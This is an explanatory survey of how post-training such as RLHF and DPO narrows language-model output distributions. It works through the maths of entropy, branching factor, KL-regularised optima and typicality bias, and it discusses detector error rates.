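# Entropy collapse after post-training, and whether it makes language models detectable, uniform and overconfident

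## What do post-training, entropy and detection mean here?

In research on language models, entropy collapse is a large fall in the randomness of a model's outputs during training. Researchers mostly discuss it in connection with post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. They call the model at the end of that first phase the base model. Post-trained models are also called "aligned", "instruct" or "chat" models, and chatbots run on them. Unlike most base models, they follow instructions. They also tend to give very similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

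A simple test shows the difference. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, prompted models for a uniformly random integer between 0 and 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They used Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, in its base form and in four post-trained versions. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly over the range, with 7 somewhat ahead. All four post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own post-trained version returned it most of the time.

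Counting answers leaves some sampling noise, so Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, directly computed the probability of every possible answer when a model is asked for a random integer between 1 and 30. A fair draw gives each number a probability of 0.033. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gives 17 a probability of 0.031, and the post-trained version gives it 0.9996. This is the most extreme of the 15 pairs of models. In OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the probability of 17 rises only from 0.038 to 0.19. In all 15 pairs, the post-trained model spreads its probability less evenly than the base model, but the models don't all shift toward the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. The prompt format may account for some of the gap, because base models need a different kind of prompt. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples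 to continue and the post-trained models a chat message with the start of the reply filled in.

An answer can be predictable, meaning easy to guess in advance, without being recognizable as machine-written. The following sections cover whether preference tuning, the part of post-training that pushes a model toward responses people like, makes outputs more predictable and therefore easier to detect. They also cover what such an effect would show about the training.

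### Next-token distributions, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

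P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The text so far fixes the model's probability distribution over the next token, so all the randomness comes from drawing a token from that distribution. Two runs of one prompt differ when a different token is drawn at some step, and from then on the model is predicting from two different texts.

Users can adjust how tokens are drawn, usually by changing the temperature. The model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at temperature 2 they become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Temperature 0 means always taking the top token. Users can also set top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the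 smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.8, the third token in the temperature 1 example is discarded and the other two probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375.

Temperature can only stretch or shrink the existing gaps between logits, and some gaps are too wide for the available settings to shrink enough. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, describe a case where the top two logits are 14 apart, which makes the first option about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split between the two would require a temperature near 17, but the commercial interface they used only goes up to 2. Ansari's figures above are for temperature 1 with no truncation, so they describe the models' own distributions, unaltered by sampling settings.

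### The stages of post-training

A base model is trained only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

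Four methods do most of the work of getting from one to the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction, but on example responses to instructions. The model learns the format of a reply and the basic habit of answering. At each position in an example response, training makes the token that appears there more probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between two responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model so that the responses it samples score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

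Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. RLHF and DPO make up preference tuning. Both use judgments of whole responses, while SFT trains the model token by token. According to Lambert, models mostly learn style from preference tuning.

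Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic test instead of raters' preferences. The model samples attempts at a maths problem or coding task, a program checks whether the answer is right or the code runs correctly, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models that went through this sequence. The Allen Institute released the data and a saved copy of the model for every stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage did. Two branches, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A third, RL-Zero, applies the reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Post-training took about nine days for the larger Think model, compared with about 47 days of training for the base model.

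Other developers stop earlier or leave stages out. Training for Zephyr, an open model, ends at DPO, and Jang and colleagues describe the post-trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 as trained with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. Because "post-trained" covers several training procedures, comparing a base model with its finished version is not enough to tell which stage caused a difference.

### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

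The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have surprisals of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 nats.

Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log p = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03 nats

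Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is easier to picture. Here e^1.03 is about 2.8, so the draw is as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats and exactly 3 choices. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compares models by their branching factor, which is the same quantity averaged over the tokens of a longer output.

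In these units, Ansari's results for Gemma 3 4B fall from about 28.5 effective choices out of 30 in the base version to 1.0 in the post-trained version. For OLMo-2 7B, they fall from about 29 to about 13.

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution before anything is drawn from it, while surprisal is a property of a particular text under a particular model. Any model can be used to compute surprisal, including one that didn't write the text, and the result also depends on the context that model is given. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, scored short stories by their average surprisal per token. One "story" that consisted of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token because the scoring model had no prompt or earlier text from which to predict it. They fixed the problem by putting the writing prompt before every story.

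The third quantity, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q log(q / p)

and it equals the extra surprisal, on average, when P scores samples drawn from Q instead of Q scoring them itself. Suppose post-training turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.39 nats, or about 1.5 effective choices, and the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.37 nats. In the other direction it is 0.52, so the order matters. The drift penalty in RLHF is normally a KL divergence of this kind, between the model in training and the model it started from.

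Samples from the new model have an average surprisal of 0.39 + 0.37 = 0.76 nats under the old model, compared with 1.03 for the old model's own samples. Text from a sharpened distribution can therefore be unusually predictable even under a model that never went through the sharpening. A distribution can also change without losing entropy. Swapping the old model's first and last probabilities, to get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, leaves the entropy at 1.03 nats but produces a divergence of 0.27.

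### Detectors and their error rates

A detector of machine text gives each passage a score, which is higher the more machine-made the passage looks. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every passage that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags.

A detector might give four machine texts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four human texts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four machine texts and one of the four human texts, for a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 50%.

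AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without depending on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text. In the example, the machine text has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores do help distinguish the two kinds of text, but human texts tend to score higher.

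A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be unusable, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, at the true-positive rate of 75% and false-positive rate of 25% above. The detector flags 75 machine essays and 225 human ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag only nine human essays. Many evaluations therefore fix a low false-positive rate and report how much machine text the detector catches.

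### Four properties to keep apart

Discussions of post-training often treat "less random", "less varied", "overconfident" and "obviously AI" as one complaint. They refer to four different measurements:

- Entropy is how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token, or over whole answers.
- Semantic diversity is how much several answers to one prompt differ in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measure it separately from variety of wording, since a model can phrase one idea in twenty ways. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sample a hundred metaphors for time and tally what each one likens time to, a river or a thief, however the sentence runs.
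- Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right.
- Distinguishability is how well a test can tell samples of two sources apart. The sources may be a post-trained model and human writers, or a post-trained model and its own base model, and the two comparisons can come out differently.

A model can have low entropy and still be well calibrated. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to Paris as the capital of France, it has almost no entropy on that question, and its confidence is justified. A model with high entropy can also be easy to detect, for example if its answers vary in everything except one sentence at the end that no person would write.

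How predictable a model's answers are does not by itself determine how easily they can be distinguished from human answers. In four pooled studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people who had to name a number from 0 to 9 chose 7. Suppose a model always answers 7, so its output has zero entropy. A detector that flags every 7 catches all of the model's answers, but it also flags 28% of the human ones. If the detector instead sees ten answers at a time, from either the model or ten different people, and flags only sets of ten 7s, the false-positive rate drops to about three in a million, although the model is exactly as predictable as before.

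## How is the narrowing of outputs measured, and how large is it?

The effective number of choices is easy to interpret for a single draw, such as one number between 1 and 30. A story takes hundreds of draws, so researchers use the branching factor, which averages the effective number of choices over all the tokens in an answer. Post-training usually cuts it by a factor of two to five, depending on the task, prompt format and sampling settings. The branching factor also counts differences in wording that a reader might not care about, so many studies compare finished answers as well.

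### The branching factor

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. The entropy H of the whole answer is therefore the sum of the entropies at each step, each averaged over the texts the model might have written by then. If a model writes three-token answers with an average entropy of 1.03 nats at the first step, 0.69 at the second and 0 at the third, then H is 1.72 nats and the effective number of answers is e^1.72, or about 5.6.

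To turn this into a number per token, Yang and colleagues compare the possible answers to the tips of a tree that forks at every token. A regular tree with B branches at each fork and N forks in a row has B^N tips. Setting that equal to the effective number of answers gives

B^N = e^H, so B = e^(H/N)

In the example, B is e^(1.72/3), or about 1.77. The real tree has more than two branches at the first fork and only one at the last. B is the number of branches each fork would have in a regular tree with the same effective number of tips.

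Researchers estimate H from sampled answers, because computing it exactly for a long answer would mean going through every text the model could write. They can compute the full entropy at every step of each sampled answer by summing over the whole vocabulary. Adding up the surprisals of the tokens the model drew takes less computation.

Averaging the surprisal of the sampled tokens works as an estimate because the entropy of each step is, by definition, the expected surprisal of the token drawn there. A token may be more or less surprising than expected, but the difference averages to zero whatever came before, so the differences tend to cancel over a long answer. After N tokens their sum is typically of the order of √N, so the error per token shrinks as 1/√N. In tests on a post-trained Llama 3 model, Yang and colleagues found that the error became small within about 20 tokens. For short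 answers they compute the entropy in full.

This cancellation happens within one answer, and other answers to the same prompt may have much higher or lower entropy. With few samples, the estimate is usually too low. For example, suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and splits the other 0.01 equally among 100 rare answers, so its entropy is 0.10 nats. In 61% of cases, a set of 50 samples contains no rare answer, and the average surprisal is then 0.01 nats, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining cases it is at least 0.19 nats, nearly double the true value. The errors balance over many repetitions, but a researcher normally runs the experiment once. Estimating entropy by counting how often each whole answer appears works even less well for long texts, because the estimate from 50 samples can never exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats, however many answers the model can give.

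Yang and colleagues' estimate for one model kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They call the shortfall systematic, which is hard to reconcile with their proof that surprisal is right on average. Rare answers like those in the example are a more likely cause. Their advice to treat the absolute values as lower bounds and put more trust in comparisons between models is sensible in either case.

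### How far post-training lowers it

Their main study covered base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions, news writing, stories based on a human-written plot, writing on a topic while avoiding banned words, and continuing random strings. They drew 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, so the figures leave out the least likely tokens at each step. They also computed the factor for every five tokens to track how it changed over the course of the answer.

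Overall, the post-trained models' branching factors were two to five times lower than those of their base models. The gap was widest at the start of the answer, where the base models averaged about 12 and the post-trained models about 1.2. If those values stayed the same for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion (12^10) effective openings and the post-trained model about six (1.2^10). The base model's branching factor falls as it writes, so 62 billion is too high, but the comparison shows how quickly a difference per token multiplies.

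Post-training also had far more influence than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. More detail didn't reliably narrow the output. In the banned-words task, a longer list raised the branching factor.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) also measures the branching factor in three newer pairs of models, using 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt. The table gives the branching factor of each base model, then of its post-trained version.

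| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

The factor falls in all twelve cases, but by very different amounts. The Qwen base model's factor on maths was already close to 1, so it could fall only slightly. Gemma's factor for sentence completion fell more than fivefold. In stories, the post-trained models still have two or three effective choices per token, which allows an enormous number of possible texts over the length of a story.

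Some of the narrowing is not caused by post-training. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor tends to fall as an answer goes on, even when the prompt is a random string. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own new text. They conclude that conditioning on its own output narrows a model's choices, and that post-training lowers the branching factor and makes its early fall steeper. An assistant-style opening can also lower a base model's branching factor, as a later section describes. Because the branching factor changes over the course of an answer, a fair comparison has to use the same positions in the text.

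A low branching factor also helps explain why sampling settings have so little effect on post-trained models. If one token already has a probability of 0.97, top-p sampling or a lower temperature can raise it by at most 0.03. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the top-p cutoff of 0.9, accuracy on science and maths exam questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base version of Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the post-trained version. The difference was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the base model lost 31% of its score and the post-trained model lost 20%, well above the 10% that the researchers describe as typical for post-trained models.

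### Comparing finished answers

The branching factor treats "begin" and "start" as two branches even if everything after them is the same. To find out whether answers differ in content, researchers draw several answers to one prompt and compare them. Four measures are common, and Karouzos and colleagues use a version of each:

- Distinct n-grams measure variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the basic score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat more, so a corrected version divides by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws: U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)), for U different n-grams among T in total and a vocabulary of size V.
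- Embedding distance measures variety of meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers.
- Entailment-based diversity measures whether answers imply or contradict each other. A classifier estimates both probabilities for each pair, and the score is 1 minus the average of P(entails) − P(contradicts). It is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they tend to conflict.
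- The Vendi score is an effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of the similarities between all K answers, divided by K. The eigenvalues λ of that table add up to 1 and describe how far the answers spread in independent directions. The score is e^(−Σ λ log λ), the same formula as for the effective number of tokens. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they have nothing in common.

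The distinct 1-gram score, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, can be higher for a model that repeats one idea than for a model that offers several. Suppose one model suggests four things to do at the weekend: "Go for a walk in the hills", "Try a hike up a nearby mountain", "Lace up your boots and hit a trail" and "Spend Saturday trekking outdoors". Another model suggests "Go to the museum", "Go to the beach", "Go to the opera" and "Go to the market". The first model's answers all suggest a hike, but they contain 22 different words out of 26, for a score of 0.85. The second model's answers suggest four different outings, but they contain only 7 different words out of 16, for a score of 0.44.

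Now suppose an embedding model gives every pair of hiking answers a similarity of 0.9, and every pair of "Go to the" answers a similarity of 0.2. The embedding distances are then 0.1 and 0.8, and the Vendi scores are 1.4 and 3.8, which is much closer to how a person would judge the variety in each set. But these scores are only as reliable as the embedding model. A real one might well give "Go to the beach" and "Go to the opera" a similarity above 0.2, because they share most of their words.

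The measures also diverge on real models. When Karouzos and colleagues compared story answers from the base Olmo 3 model and the final Think model, the corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Yet the entailment score for the Think stories was 1.12, so they were still classified as logically distinct. Across all 15 tasks, the average Vendi score for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

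The branching factor doesn't reliably track these measures either. Yang and colleagues found that its correlation with distinct n-grams could be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task. Cheng and colleagues found a closer link with embedding distance, but the link differs between base and post-trained models. For the same increase in entropy per token, embedding diversity rose almost three times as much in post-trained models as in base models (on the log-odds scale of their regression). Much of a base model's extra entropy may therefore go into variation that changes the meaning little, so a fourfold fall in the branching factor doesn't imply a fourfold fall in the number of ideas.

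### What can distort the comparison

Length is the most obvious problem, because post-trained models usually write more. Longer answers repeat more n-grams, and an embedding compresses a long text into one vector, which can blur the differences between answers. Length even affects whether entropy appears to rise or fall. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, Cheng and colleagues found that total entropy rose by 29% after post-training, from 692 to 892 nats, although the branching factor fell from 8.68 to 2.16. Their figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,100. The base model often completed the prompt as a short text and then stopped. In stories by Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, total entropy fell by 64%.

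The prompts usually differ too. Researchers give a post-trained model its chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, and give the base model plain text. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five post-trained models with and without their templates. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons of embedding distance or variety of topics. For one set of short stories by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The template also lowered token entropy during the first 50 steps and weakened the effect of raising the temperature.

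Part of the measured gap between base and post-trained models may thus come from the template. It is unclear how much, because Yun and colleagues ran only post-trained models in this comparison. Dropping the template to avoid this effect can make answers worse. In a small model they trained themselves, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 39% to 24% without it.

A low sampling temperature can hide the gap almost completely. At a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, common settings for benchmarks, Yang and colleagues measured branching factors on exam questions of 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at 0.6 but still found large falls in embedding distance. The two results don't conflict, because Karouzos and colleagues used other models and a wider range of tasks. However, a small gap in branching factor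 at a low temperature is poor evidence that post-training preserved variety.

The branching factor is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits text. If one tokenizer splits a text into fewer, longer tokens than another, the same total entropy is divided among fewer tokens and the branching factor is higher. Yang and colleagues state the opposite, which can't be right. To compare model families, they divide each base model's branching factor by that of its post-trained version, which uses the same tokenizer, rather than comparing raw values. This helps, but the ratio still depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer split the same texts into 25% more tokens, a fourfold reduction would become about threefold.

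Base models can also score well on variety by writing nonsense. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having models write programs, which they could run. Each of the 108 prompts described an input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and they treated two valid programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test. The base version of Llama 3.1 looked most varied by embedding distance, but very few of its programs were valid. When the measure took validity into account, post-trained models scored higher than base models.

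That reversal mostly reflects how many programs worked. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more repetitive programs than models that had stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Their pairwise score also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so errors can raise it. Karouzos and colleagues separated out the effect of errors by measuring embedding distance again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in distance remained. On one coding test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the lost variety there had been among wrong answers.

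Finally, an average over tokens can hide variation in the few tokens that matter. Suppose a model answers a question in 100 tokens. It picks "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and that choice fixes the rest. Its branching factor is 2^(1/100), or 1.007, even though two sampled answers disagree half the time. A model that always says "Yes" but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of the other 99 tokens has a branching factor of 1.99.

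Something like this may be happening in the exam questions at a temperature of 0.6. The two versions of Llama-3-70B had nearly equal branching factors (1.31 and 1.28) and nearly equal accuracy, but the base model's score varied much more between samples, with a standard deviation of 28 against 16. The small difference in branching factor might compound, since over 200 tokens it multiplies to a factor of about 100. Or the base model might be less certain at the few tokens that decide the answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the entropy at each token.

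## Why does preference tuning concentrate probability on few answers?

Preference tuning has a target distribution given by an exact formula, and with common settings that distribution puts most of the probability on a few answers. Raters' liking for familiar text narrows it further, because it favours the most common of several equally good answers. Training can also make the model's distribution narrower than the target. Most of the evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so it applies only partly to preference tuning.

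### The distribution that training aims at

RLHF trains a model π to maximise

J(π) = (average reward r(y) over answers y from π) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The number β sets the price of drifting away from it. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in J makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

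J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same target. Its loss comes from solving the formula for the reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, one of them earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The odds of the better answer rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. With β at 1, they would be 0.55 and 0.45. With β at 0.01, the worse answer would appear about once in 485 million samples.

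The penalty protects variety only weakly, because it rises only slightly when the model drops an answer. A model that always gave the better of the two answers would have a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from the reference. At a β of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.069, less than the 0.1 gain in average reward. Developers don't always fix β in advance. According to *Lecture 10* on the website of Lambert's RLHF Book, the first RLHF work on language models chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training to stay near it.

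The exponential also turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's output. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the original model gave A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives A 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme version of this "preference collapse" and attributes it to the KL penalty. It proposes a different penalty that would make the model's answers split in the same proportions as the preferences in the reward model.

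### When several answers are equally good

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and wrong answers have the other 0.90. A checker gives a reward of 1 to either solution and 0 to any wrong answer. With a very small β, the probability of a wrong answer falls to almost zero and the solutions end up at about 0.9 and 0.1. The rarer solution is then ten times as likely as before, but still only one-ninth as likely as the other.

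*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) concludes from these ratios that the objective's optimal solution is itself collapsed. If so, more computing power or a better optimiser wouldn't help, since a perfect optimiser would reach that narrow target exactly. With a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as one that was equally likely before tuning.

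When answers differ in both reward and probability under the reference model, β determines which is more likely after tuning. In one of their examples, the common answer earns a reward of 0.75 and has a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rare one earns 1.0 and has a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely only when β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. A larger β favors the common answer, and a smaller one favors the rare, higher-reward answer. Both get a substantial share of the probability only within a fairly narrow range of β.

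The argument is hard to dispute when rewards are unequal and β is small, but "collapse" is too strong a word when rewards are equal. If the reference model gives two correct solutions a probability of 0.05 each, both end up near 0.5, and the correct answers are as varied as before. The objective preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so a rare good answer stays as rare relative to a common one as it was in the reference model.

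*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) responds with a proof that the same optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, provided the reference does, and concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it counts only a fall to exactly zero probability as collapse. An answer with a probability of 10^−43 would pass that test, though nobody will ever see it. The proof doesn't establish how many different answers will appear in a hundred samples.

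Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF normally uses the "reverse" direction, KL(π‖π_ref), which textbooks describe as mode-seeking because a simple curve fitted this way to a distribution with two peaks tends to cover only one. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) makes this case for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and recommends other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that the textbook description applies to models too simple to match their target, and that a language model is flexible enough to represent several peaks. They also derive the optimum for a penalty in the forward direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which has a different form, βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. But equally rewarded answers still keep the probability ratio they had under π_ref, so changing the direction alone wouldn't promote the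 rare ones.

### Raters prefer familiar text

So far, the formula leaves ties alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences break them. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to think it more truthful. If raters do this too, the reward will contain a bonus for typical text. Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability under a base model as the measure of typicality:

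r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are thus the reference probabilities raised to a power greater than 1 and renormalized. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up with 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of choices falls from 2.8 to 1.9. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would reproduce the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that more ratings wouldn't prevent it either.

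The power applies to whole answers, so its effect differs from that of lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose half of a model's answers start with "A" and always continue in the same way, while the other half start with "B" and continue in ten equally likely ways. A lower temperature leaves the split between A and B at 50/50. A power of 3 raises A's share to 99%, because each B answer had a probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the A answer. Openings with many possible continuations therefore become less likely relative to those with few. This may partly explain why the gap in branching factor between base and post-trained models is widest at the start of an answer.

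To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed answers of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The response with the higher log-likelihood per token under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one response's log-likelihood per token was higher by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times higher. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

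Matching on correctness is a sensible but incomplete control. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may well be more predictable, so part of α could reflect real quality. In a second test, on four more preference datasets, a base model assigned the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test has a bigger problem, because its pairs weren't matched on correctness at all, and in one of the datasets the judge was GPT-4 instead of a person.

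These estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power 1 + α/β would be 6.7. For a 200-token response, the total log-probability is 200 times the per-token average, so the matching α is 0.57/200 and the power is only 1.03. The effect still isn't negligible, because the probabilities of whole responses differ enormously. One standard deviation of typicality in the HelpSteer pairs adds about 0.35 to the reward, which at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more typical response over the other by about 33. The evidence for the direction of the bias is good, but the amount of narrowing depends on β, the scale of the rewards and how much a model's own answers differ in typicality.

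Typicality bias can't explain every case. In Ansari's test, the base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than an equal share of the probability, so at least one other number was more likely. Sharpening the distribution Ansari measured, by raising its probabilities to any power above 1, would have made that number even more likely relative to 17. Yet the post-trained version almost always chose 17. Prompt format may be part of the reason, and so may fine-tuning before the preference stage, which changes the reference model.

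### How training can overshoot the target

Developers often drop the KL penalty when they train on checkable tasks. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set its weight, β, to 0 by default when training 11 base models on maths and coding problems. Without a penalty, any distribution over the top-scoring answers is optimal, so the one the model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

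At each step, the model samples several answers to a prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In an idealised version, each step of size η adds η times the advantage to the answer's logit. After t steps, the probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(ηt × r(y)), which is the KL-regularised optimum with β equal to 1/(ηt). In this version, training for longer without a KL penalty has the same effect as training to the optimum with a weaker penalty.

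*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses idealised dynamics to argue that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward.

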